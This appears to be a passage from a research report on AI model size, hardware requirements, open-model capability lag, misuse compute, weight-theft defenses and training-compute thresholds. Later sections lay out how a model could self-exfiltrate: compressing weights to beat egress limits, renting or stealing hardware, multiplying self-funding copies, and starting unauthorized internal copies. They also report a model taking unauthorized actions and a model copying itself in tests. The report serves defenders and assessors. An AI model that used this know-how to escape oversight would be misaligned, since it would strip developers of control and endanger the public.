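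This is evidence against a rapid leap, but Yudkowsky allowed at least a century for reaching his 1995 computer. Game programmers stopped finding large improvements, but they may not have found the best possible algorithms. The brain also had to control a body and keep an animal alive, so evolution did not select for the smallest system that could do science or break into a network.

### Why this says little about current language models

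These estimates all concern the best software that someone might eventually write. Byrnes was confident in 2023 that an AI with von Neumann's ability would need important new ideas. He doubted his own conclusion most because researchers might miss a principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with much larger models. In that case, a small AGI could be possible even though nobody knew how to build one.

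People learn from far less language than current models do. Someone who heard or read 20,000 words a day would take in about 146 million words in 20 years, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the number of tokens Kimi K2 was trained on. At Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, those 20 years would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of Kimi K2's training compute. Cannell puts the equivalent on graphics processors at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which could be more than Kimi K2 needed. Neither estimate includes what evolution contributed before the person was born.

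Language models also use storage and arithmetic in different proportions from the brain. At ten tokens per second, the 1-trillion-parameter example model does 6.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, less than 1% of Byrnes's estimate for the brain. But at 2 bits per parameter, it can store 2 trillion bits, twice his revised limit. We therefore can't derive a parameter count for a language model from the brain's storage and arithmetic. The figure of 50 billion parameters is the size a model would need to store as much information as Byrnes first attributed to a brain. It isn't evidence that training such a model would give it a person's abilities.

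A model with only a narrow ability may be able to be far smaller than the brain. Byrnes estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess better than any person. For comparison, a honeybee has about a billion synapses. But chess has simple rules and little to model, whereas hacking involves many kinds of software and people. Nobody knows where the requirements for hacking fall between those for chess and those for the full range of human thought.

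The comparison is most useful for catching lower bounds that are too high. Suppose an assessor calculates that an ability some people have requires at least 100 terabytes of stored information. That is ten times Cannell's estimate of the brain's entire capacity and a thousand times Byrnes's revised limit, so the calculation probably contains a mistake.

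## Converting model size into hardware

Comparisons with the brain are little help in working out which machines can run today's language models, but simple arithmetic gives a good answer.

### How much memory a model needs

The weights of a model with N parameters, stored at b bits each, take up N × b / 8 bytes. Going from 16 bits to 4 therefore shrinks the dense example model from 60 gigabytes to 15 and the mixture of experts from 2,000 to 500. For a model with 30 billion parameters, this reduction lowers scores only slightly on most tests.

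Running the model takes more memory than this. For every token in the text so far, the model keeps a set of intermediate numbers at each layer, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and it grows in proportion to the length of the text. With T tokens of text and c bytes of cache per token, the total is

memory = N × b / 8 + c × T + overhead

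In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI used this sum to find the largest model that fits on one gaming card. It assumed 4-bit files that average 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 7 gigabytes of cache for 8,000 tokens, and 2 gigabytes of software overhead. On these assumptions, Nvidia's RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes, holds up to about 27 billion parameters. The newer RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes, holds about 40 billion.

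The dense example model needs about 25 gigabytes in total, so it fits on the newer card but is slightly too large for the older one. Some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the cache to about 16 gigabytes and the example model's total to 34, too much for either card. The largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 would then have about 25 billion parameters. Software can shrink the cache, so none of these limits is firm.

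At 4 bits, the weights of the mixture-of-experts model fill 16 of the newer cards, leaving no room for a cache. Epoch gives a price of just under $2,500 per card, so the cards alone would cost up to $40,000. Most hobbyists could not afford that, but a criminal group could.

### How fast a model runs

To produce one token, the processor reads every active weight from memory. This sets a ceiling on speed:

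tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (active parameters × b / 8)

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read per second. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the top MacBook Pro has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads 614 gigabytes per second. The table also includes a solid-state drive that reads 7 gigabytes per second, which is typical for a fast drive.

| | Dense example | Mixture of experts |
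|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 15 GB | 500 GB |
| Weights read per token, at 4 bits | 15 GB | 16 GB |
| Highest speed from memory at 614 GB per second | 41 tokens per second | 38 tokens per second |
| Highest speed from a drive at 7 GB per second | 0.5 tokens per second | 0.4 tokens per second |

The two models have almost the same ceiling because they have almost the same number of active parameters. But the laptop has enough memory for eight copies of the dense model and only a quarter of the mixture of experts, so the latter's figure of 38 tokens per second applies only to a machine with far more memory.

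Real speeds fall below the ceiling set by memory bandwidth. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that a dense 70-billion-parameter model, which reads about 40 gigabytes per token, produced 8 to 12 tokens per second on the previous MacBook Pro. That laptop read 546 gigabytes per second, so the model's ceiling was about 14 tokens per second. GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, produced 40 to 60, although its ceiling was above 200. Reading so few weights takes little time, so other work probably accounts for most of the delay. Speed also drops by 30 to 50% once the text passes about 10,000 tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* attributes the shortfall on the RTX 5090 to severe software bottlenecks that extra memory cannot fix.

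The ceiling applies to one text at a time. A processor that has read a weight can use it for several texts at once, until arithmetic becomes the limit. The RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second, enough to read the dense model's 15 gigabytes about 67 times per second. Its 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second would be enough for about 1,400 tokens per second. It could therefore write about 20 short texts in parallel in little more time than one takes. A mixture of experts gains less from this, because different texts use different experts. Someone sending thousands of emails can use all 1,400 tokens per second, but someone carrying out a single intrusion cannot, because each step depends on the last.

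### What one computer can run now

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* identified the best open-weight model that the top MacBook Pro could run at 5 or more tokens per second at several dates. It compared models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. The best score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes throughout, so almost all the improvement came from the models.

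The model that scored 47 was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. It fits on the laptop because a programmer stored most of its experts at about 2 bits per weight, shrinking the file to 81 gigabytes. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits. Both scores come from uncompressed versions running in data centers, so the laptop versions would do somewhat worse. The article describes the rise in scores as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but an average test score of 40 doesn't mean a model is twice as intelligent as one that scores 20.

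In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a dense open-weight model for consumer graphics cards. It has 30 billion parameters, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop*, which makes it close in size to the dense example. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B came out the same month. Willison (2026) notes in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the model scored one point below two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

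### How long frontier performance takes to reach cheap hardware

In an August 2025 study, Epoch compared the best open models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. Epoch fitted a trend line to each group and measured the average time between them. The small models were 6 to 12 months behind. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, but 12.4 on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

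Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The LM Arena result fits this warning, because developers can prepare for a fixed set of test questions more easily than for votes on users' own questions. They can still tune a model to please voters, though.

There seems to be no newer estimate for a single card, but GPQA Diamond scores allow a rough check. Qwen3.8 27B scores 90.5%, while the best score in Epoch's data from a year earlier was 87%, by xAI's Grok 4. On that test, at least, models that fit on a single card still lag the best models by no more than about a year.

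In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had been four months behind the closed frontier on average since January. For each day, Epoch measured how far back it had to go to find a leading closed model that was not significantly better than that day's best open one. The lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score. Epoch says the true gap may be larger because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models.

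*How far behind are open models?* (2026) measured the first effect on 17 benchmarks. For each score threshold, it counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach that score. The gap was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. These figures could be too high, because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, and some developers of closed models may have seen some of the private questions. The paper still suggests that the gap is even wider on real work, since developers train mostly on the kinds of tasks that tests contain.

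| Estimate | Open models compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Those that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Any size, many tests | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Any size, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Any size, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two large models, hacking tests | 4 to 7 |
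| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Any size, hacking tests | 6 to 7 |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so the gap it measured had narrowed. The October figure is for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, and comes from *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch's studies of the subject. A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when closed models improve quickly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

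Only the first row concerns cheap hardware. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 380 gigabytes at 4 bits. That would fill 12 gaming cards, before counting any memory for the cache. To estimate when one card will be enough, an assessor has to add the time it takes to fit the same capability into a smaller model.

### Puri's simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of RAND asked how much hardware some existing kinds of harm would take. Puri began with public leaderboard scores for more than 5,000 open models, averaged over six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date and target score, Puri found the models that had reached the score by that date and took the 25th percentile of their sizes. For an average score of 35%, that size fell roughly tenfold in a year.

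This is close to the elevenfold yearly fall that the Densing Law implies, but the two estimates aren't independent, because both rest on public tests of many of the same models. The figure also covers only the period before the leaderboard closed in February 2025. The measure depends on what people choose to upload. If hobbyists post hundreds of variants of one successful small model, the lower quarter shifts toward that size even though nobody has made a smaller model that reaches the score. Puri acknowledges that some developers have tuned their models to these tests.

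Puri then simulated campaigns modeled on real cases:

- Fraudulent emails to about 1,000 employees of one company, as in a 2015 fraud that cost the networking firm Ubiquiti more than $46 million.
- A disinformation campaign on the scale of a network of 13,000 fake accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum.
- Phone calls in a cloned voice, which have to answer the victim within one or two seconds.
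- About 100,000 fake nude images for blackmail.

For each campaign, Puri split the work into pieces of text, images and audio and measured what each piece required on an Nvidia V100, a data-center chip from 2017. The simulations varied the number of messages, their length and the size of the language model, from 2 to 30 billion parameters. Puri then raised the upper end of each resulting range tenfold to allow for steps the simulation left out, such as researching the victims, and reduced the lower end tenfold because an attacker could run the models more efficiently than Puri had assumed.

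Much of the estimated range for every campaign fell within the limits of a single V100 or Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. US export controls covered neither chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed even the upper estimates.

At 100 tokens each, the disinformation campaign's 65,000 posts come to 6.5 million tokens. A MacBook Pro running the dense example model at 41 tokens per second would need 44 hours to generate them, and the original campaign lasted two weeks.

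Puri estimated the computation behind examples of ordinary work and concluded that each needs more than any of the harmful campaigns, but Puri's figures do not fully support this. The table compares the estimates for ordinary work with the computation needed to generate text for two of the campaigns, calculated from Puri's ranges at 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Workload | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
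| Transcribing calls for a 20-person call center, 8 hours | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening email for 1,000 employees, 8 hours | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| **Fraudulent email campaign** | 10¹⁵ to 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| **Disinformation campaign** | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Recognizing objects for a self-driving car, 4 hours | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training a recommendation system once | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

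The call center needs far less than the disinformation campaign, and only the recommendation system clearly needs more than both campaigns. The figure for screening email appears to contain an error. The calculation uses 800,000 tokens, but a thousand employees with 100 emails each, at 100 tokens per email, make 10 million. Correcting this would raise the total to about 10¹⁶ FLOP, the low end of the range for the disinformation campaign.

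Puri's practical conclusion still holds after these corrections. Harmful and ordinary workloads overlap so much that any hardware limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate business and research.

### From a benchmark score to a dangerous task

The simulations measure the cost of producing the messages but do not test whether a small model's messages would deceive anyone. Puri says models under 30 billion parameters are not yet proven to be good enough. The email campaign also assumes that the attacker already controls the company accounts it needs, and gaining that control may be harder than producing the messages.

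Puri cites some direct evidence that small models can persuade people and produce convincing fake media. In one experiment, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people could tell real faces or voices from ones generated by tiny models only about 60% of the time.

The evidence on phishing is weaker. Researchers found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 could write phishing emails as persuasive as an expert's. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so Puri points out that several open models under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in LM Arena's ranking. But a model can win votes for its answers to everyday questions and still be worse at deceiving a particular employee. An assessor would have to give the small model the same phishing test to find out whether it matches Claude 3.5.

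Qwen3.8 27B's scores depend heavily on the choice of test. It scores 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the set of computer tasks on which Migdał found that its 4-bit file matched the original. It scores 5.6% on a later edition, Terminal-Bench 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. The same model's score on the Intelligence Index fell from 52 in August to 20 by December because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new set of nine tests. On the old index, it was one point behind a model with 753 billion parameters, but that is poor evidence that it could replace the larger model in an attack on a network. Bojie Li's fitted line predicts a gap of 23 points between models of those two sizes on obscure facts.

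Forecasts have the same weakness. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, and called the estimate conservative. Shrinking from 753 billion parameters to 40 billion in that time would mean halving the size about every 4 months, slightly slower than the Densing Law. On the old index, Qwen3.8 27B almost matched GLM-5.2 within two months of the larger model's release. On a test of rare facts, a model small enough for the card might take many years to match it, and nobody has measured how quickly the size needed for whole network attacks shrinks.

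Testing the dangerous task directly avoids this guesswork. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An assessor can record GLM-5.3's size as a demonstrated size for that task without assuming anything about how benchmark scores relate to attacks.

### Running fast enough to matter

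A report that a model "runs" on cheap hardware may omit how slow it is. Colibrì, an experimental program, runs a 1.5-terabyte model on a computer with 25 gigabytes of memory. The memory holds less than 2% of the model, so the computer has to keep nearly all of the weights on a drive. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, concedes that the program is slow.

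Choosing which parts of a model to keep in fast memory can reduce the delay. *AI On Your Gaming PC* (Williams, 2026) describes Strata, a program that runs a 125-billion-parameter model on gaming hardware. The model has 24,576 small experts and needs only a few of them for each token, so keeping the right ones in fast memory can save a lot of time. It saves less if the text keeps requiring new experts.

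Whether a speed is good enough depends on the task. A scam call in Puri's simulation needs a reply of up to 30 tokens within one or two seconds. The dense example model could generate that reply in 0.7 seconds when run from the laptop's memory, but would take about a minute when run from a drive, which is too long to keep a victim on the line. The slower speed could still work for disinformation posts, which can be generated overnight.

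Attacks on networks fall in between. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each simulated attack, and the model probably reads most of them, such as the output of its tools and its own earlier steps. On the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8 27B wrote about 1.3 tokens for every 100 it read. At that ratio, a full run would include about 1.3 million written tokens, which would take the dense example model at least 9 hours on the laptop and about a month with the weights read from a drive. Processing the input tokens would add to both times, though a computer can process many of them in a single pass through the weights.

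Nine hours is less than the 20 hours that AISI estimates a human expert would need for The Last Ones. A month would give defenders many more chances to notice the intruder, and a password stolen in the first week might no longer work in the fourth. The delay matters much less to an attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of some software, because nobody is watching and several cheap computers can each search a different part of the code.

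## Applying the estimate to stolen and self-copying models

A model's size also determines how long it would take to transfer its weights out of a data center and what hardware a copy would need to run elsewhere.

A thief who has the weights doesn't have to train anything. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Besides the weights, the thief needs only hardware and the model's architecture (how the weights fit together), which the weights might reveal. The copy would run without the developer's monitoring or safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. According to RAND, the weights of at least one leading model have already leaked, and perhaps those of a second.

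### Why large weights help a defender

A 2,000-gigabyte model is much harder to steal unnoticed than most company secrets, which are small. A customer list, for example, may take up a few megabytes, which is easy to miss in a day's ordinary traffic. RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes and will keep growing, and that their size makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent.

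Anthropic applied this idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Most are standard practice at careful companies, but Anthropic calls the egress limit, which restricts outbound data, experimental. Because the weights are so large, a thief has to send out an unusual amount of data, which security systems can notice and block. Anthropic expects to lower the limit until even an attacker who has broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It sees the limit as a step toward keeping the weights on computers with no outside connection, which may eventually be necessary.

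Anthropic adds in its announcement of the measures that setting the limit forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which made it better at detecting and responding to attacks. That benefit doesn't depend on the model's size.

### How long a transfer takes

The shortest transfer time is the file size divided by the transfer limit. The table applies an invented limit of 10 gigabytes a day to the two example models. The last column also assumes, for illustration, that the defenders have a 5% chance of noticing the transfer on each day it continues, so their chance of noticing it within T days is 1 − 0.95^T.

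| File | Size | Days at 10 GB a day | Chance of detection in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 16 bits per parameter | 2,000 GB | 200 | Over 99% |
| Mixture of experts, 4 bits | 500 GB | 50 | 92% |
| Dense model, 16 bits | 60 GB | 6 | 26% |
| Dense model, 4 bits | 15 GB | 1.5 | 7% |

The same limit protects the larger model well but barely protects the smaller one. These times also assume that the thief gets the whole allowance. If ordinary traffic takes up nine-tenths of it, the 4-bit files need 500 days for the larger model and 15 days for the smaller one.

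A developer can also choose a warning time and calculate the data limit it requires. To make the transfer last at least 30 days, the developer would have to cap outgoing data at about 17 gigabytes a day for the 500-gigabyte file and half a gigabyte for the 15-gigabyte one. Plain text takes roughly 4 bytes per token, so at 1,000 tokens per answer, these caps would allow about 4 million answers a day from the larger model but only 125,000 from the smaller one. A popular service would soon exceed the smaller limit.

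*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers an even stricter limit, which would cap the total data that leaves a developer's servers over a model's whole life at less than the size of the weights. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt argues that a leading model's total output may not be much larger than its parameter count, because a developer that expected far more use would have spent more on training a better model. Prompts don't have to leave the servers, and the developer could compress the answers by having a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, predict them both inside and outside the servers. Only the information that the weaker model fails to predict would then have to leave. Greenblatt's optimistic guess is that this would come to 0.1 bits per token.

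The training figures for Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B show how much this depends on the kind of model. Both are open-weight, so their weights need no protection, but closed models may have similar proportions. The table assumes that each model writes as many tokens in its lifetime as it was trained on.

| | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens per parameter | 15.5 | 1,125 |
| Weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 16 GB |
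| Lifetime output as plain text | 62,000 GB | 144,000 GB |
| Lifetime output at 0.1 bits per token | 194 GB | 450 GB |

With the best compression, Kimi K2's lifetime output would be less than half the size of its weights, so a cap on total output could work. Qwen3-32B's output would still be 28 times the size of its weights. Small models trained on a lot of text and run cheaply for many users are the hardest to protect this way.

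Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that limiting uploads would cheaply guarantee that nobody could take the weights without getting past the data center's physical security, and about a 60% chance that it would be a useful line of defense even without a guarantee. According to a reader's later review on the LessWrong page for *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt has since commented that reasoning models have made AI models smaller, which would weaken the case for limiting uploads. The trend isn't uniform, though, since Kimi K3 has almost three times as many parameters as K2.

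### A copy in transit does not have to run

The memory estimates for running a model are too high for a model that is being stolen or is copying itself. A running model needs working space and a format that the processor can read quickly, but a file in transit only has to contain enough information for someone to rebuild a useful model later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be made considerably smaller for transfer than for running, with little loss of ability.

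A defender should therefore base the limit on the model's information content. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the mixture of experts would hold 250 gigabytes of information and the dense model 7.5 gigabytes. At 10 gigabytes a day, transferring the mixture of experts would take 25 days and transferring the dense model would take 18 hours. A security team that relied on the 200 days for the mixture of experts' 16-bit file would overestimate its warning time by a factor of eight.

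Even 25 days isn't a guaranteed minimum, because the calculation assumes a model filled to capacity and real models probably hold less. A thief may also want only part of what the model knows. Ten million detailed facts take up 37.5 megabytes, which would pass through the limit in about five minutes. Skills take up additional space that nobody can calculate, so a whole dangerous capability may take longer to leave, but no egress limit loose enough for ordinary business can guarantee that it will.

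Companies that adapt open-weight models are in an even weaker position. If a company's only secret is an adapter with 40 million parameters, the file is 80 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter and takes about 12 minutes to transfer, so the company has to protect it like any other small secret.

### Defenses that do not depend on size

A network limit does not stop someone from carrying a model out on a drive, and 500 gigabytes fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND report by Irregular, the company of one of the report's authors, counts 38 kinds of attack that could expose a model's weights.

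RAND points out that people and programs use the weights constantly but rarely need to read them freely. A developer can therefore put the weights behind an interface that lets users run the model but resists copying. This interface would work equally well for a 15-gigabyte file. The developer can also use secure hardware. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes processors that keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only during computation, which protects it even if an attacker controls the operating system.

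Several of Anthropic's other controls work the same way for models of any size. Employees must give a reason and get a second person's approval to access the weights, and the permission expires automatically. Only approved software runs on staff computers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also lists a rule that rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so a thief can't use a stolen password to perform them from their own machine.

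If prevention fails, a developer may want to prove where a stolen model came from. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark hidden in the weights and found that it took few resources to use and was reasonably hard to remove. It could help investigators trace a leak, but it cannot recover the model.

How much security a developer needs depends on the attacker. RAND's report defines five security levels. A system at the first level can stop amateurs, one at the third can stop organized criminals, and one at the fifth might stop a state that has made the developer a top target. An undated talk published by FAR.AI, *Security*, estimated that most leading developers were between the second and third levels, with a few perhaps starting on the fourth. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections do not cover states that specifically target the company, or insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights.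 According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), these exclusions remained in that report, and Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first standard for the fifth level. *Open questions*, a list of unsettled points in such a standard, includes what bandwidth limit would prevent theft. The limit has to suit both the size of the model and the expected attacker, and an estimate of the model's information content would help to set it.

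The size of a model's weights does not protect the knowledge of how to train it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a valuable technique is often compact enough to leak in a conversation or from a visible screen. A developer can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, but the techniques are also in documents, messages and employees' heads. Someone who learns the techniques still has to pay to train a model.

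### What a model would need to copy itself

An egress limit slows self-exfiltration as much as it slows theft, because the same weights have to be transferred. A model acting alone would also have to find a computer to run on and keep it running, while a thief presumably has one ready.

In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sets out what a model would need to copy itself and keep running. The weights and the software that lets the model act on its own would have to reach an outside server. The model would then have to repeatedly buy or steal computing power while pursuing its other goals. Anthropic judged that keeping this up undetected was probably near or beyond the limits of Opus 4.6. Even if nobody tried to stop the copy, there was a substantial risk that a lack of money or a technical fault would shut it down.

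That judgment applies to one model, and Anthropic warns that its evidence about a model's aims does not automatically carry over to the next one, because alignment depends heavily on the details of training. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* attributes the change mainly to a series of tests in which a later model, Mythos 5, took unauthorized actions against real targets on the internet.

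The hardware requirements are easier to estimate. The next table uses a rental price of $2 an hour for a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, a round figure chosen for the example. Its purchase prices are based on Epoch AI's figure for gaming cards.

| | Dense model, 4 bits | Mixture of experts, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| To buy | One gaming card, about $2,500 | More than 16 linked cards, over $40,000 |
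| To rent | One processor, $1,460 a month | Eight processors, $11,680 a month |
| Copies that $100,000 a month would rent | 68 | 8 |
| Time to send to a new machine at 1 gigabit per second | 2 minutes | 67 minutes |

Once the weights are outside, copying the file is quick, and the scarce resource is hardware that can run it. The number of running copies is limited by both money and machines:

copies ≤ min(budget / cost per copy, machines available / machines per copy)

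The number of machines that could host a copy depends on the size of the model. The dense model could run on a single well-equipped home computer, so its possible hosts include many privately owned machines as well as rented ones. The mixture of experts needs a server with several linked processors, and most such servers belong to companies. Spreading it across home computers would make it very slow, because every token would have to pass through each machine in turn. With 16 computers and a delay of 50 milliseconds at each step, a token would take 0.8 seconds, and a simulated network attack that requires 1.3 million written tokens would take 12 days.

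### How quickly copies could multiply

If a copy has to cover its own running costs, its income determines how fast it can spread. Suppose each copy earns e dollars a month, costs c dollars a month to run, and spends everything it earns on renting hardware for the next month. The number of copies is then multiplied by e/c every month.

If each copy of the dense model earned $2,000 a month and cost $1,460, the number of copies would grow by a factor of 1.37 each month. It would double in a little over two months and go from one to a thousand in 22 months. If each copy earned only $1,000, the number would halve in less than two months and soon reach zero. The mixture of experts would have to earn eight times as much as the dense model to break even, though a more capable model might manage that.

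This simple calculation leaves out a lot. A thousand copies looking for the same kind of work would push down what each could earn. Cloud companies could close accounts, and investigators would have months to look for the copies. However, a model using stolen computing power would pay no rent, though it would still need machines with enough memory and would lose each one whose owner noticed the heavy use.

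The number of copies running also doesn't determine how much work they can do. One 80-gigabyte processor running the dense model has room for about eight texts of 8,000 tokens each, so a single copy could work on about eight tasks at once. But a copy that reads its weights from a drive would count as running and still be too slow to do much.

A fairly small model can already copy itself in tests. In tests by Air, Reworr and colleagues (2026), a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model using a single data-center processor succeeded in a third of attempts. The closed models they tested copied an open model's weights, not their own. An assessor can therefore record 27 billion parameters as a demonstrated size for self-copying under test conditions. The result doesn't show that such a model could support itself afterward. It also doesn't show that the model could get past a developer's defenses,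 because anyone can download its weights.

A model might also start an unauthorized copy of itself inside the developer's data center. Almost no data would have to leave, and suitable hardware would already be there, so neither the egress limit nor the rental price would help prevent this. Anthropic's processors are valuable, so it relies partly on many employees noticing any unauthorized use, but it rates this as only a weak safeguard.

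### A full copy and a smaller successor

A student model made by distillation could be far smaller than the original. A student with 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each would take up 6 gigabytes, and transferring it under the example limit would take about 14 hours. But it would be a different model, so an assessor shouldn't treat it as a copy of the original.

A student model, distilled from another model's answers, may lack the original's abilities. Brown and colleagues note that such models usually perform significantly worse than the original. VibeThinker-3B does well in competition mathematics, but it has not been shown to carry out a whole network attack. If only the original model can do that, the original's size is still the one that matters for an attack.

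A distilled copy may also lack the original's aims. Anthropic says that even a small amount of further training can significantly change how a model behaves, and distillation either trains a new model from scratch or reshapes an existing one. A student model trained on a teacher's solutions to programming problems might learn to program without adopting any goals the teacher had. A model trying to preserve its goals would face the same problem as its developers, who cannot yet reliably give a model the aims they intend. Heavy compression raises a milder form of this problem, since von Rad and colleagues found that it can change a model's safety behavior independently of its performance.

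The distinction matters less for human misuse. A criminal who wants help breaking into networks needs a student model with the right skill, whether or not it shares its teacher's aims. The student's training data also routinely leaves the developer's servers as answers to customers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company counts an attempt to distill its models as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in a high-risk area such as hacking or biology. At 20,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts would take up 800 megabytes, less than two hours' worth of the 10-gigabyte daily limit.

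Anthropic instead tries to make the transcripts less useful for training by showing customers summaries of the model's reasoning and shortening the comments it makes between steps. When the company trained models on transcripts protected this way, the gains in coding and hacking were clearly smaller, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic says the protection is not yet highly robust against someone trying to get around it.

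## Applying the estimate to training-compute thresholds

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. With typical amounts of training text, both example models would fall below the thresholds in the EU, California and New York. Distilling a much smaller model would take only a few percent of their training compute.

### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). These duties began in August 2025. According to European Commission guidelines (2025), the Commission can fine developers from August 2026, by up to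 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for reasons such as its capabilities.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those rules depend on what people use a system for, not on training compute. The 10²⁵ figure comes from the original 2024 Act, which lets the Commission amend the figure, so an assessor should check the Act's current text before using it.

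The United States has no federal training-compute threshold. A 2023 executive order set one at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has opened its registration portal, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois's law also takes effect in 2027.

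| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Start date | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included | Included |
| Compute used to train a distilled model's teacher | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned since March 2026 |

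In both states, most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. New York's original act also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the March 2026 amendment removed the ban, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Crossing the threshold in either state therefore leads to disclosure and reporting requirements rather than a ban.

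### Calculating a model's training compute

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The table applies this rule to the two example models, using assumed amounts of training text, and to two real models. Kimi K3's amount of training text is assumed to be the same as Kimi K2's.

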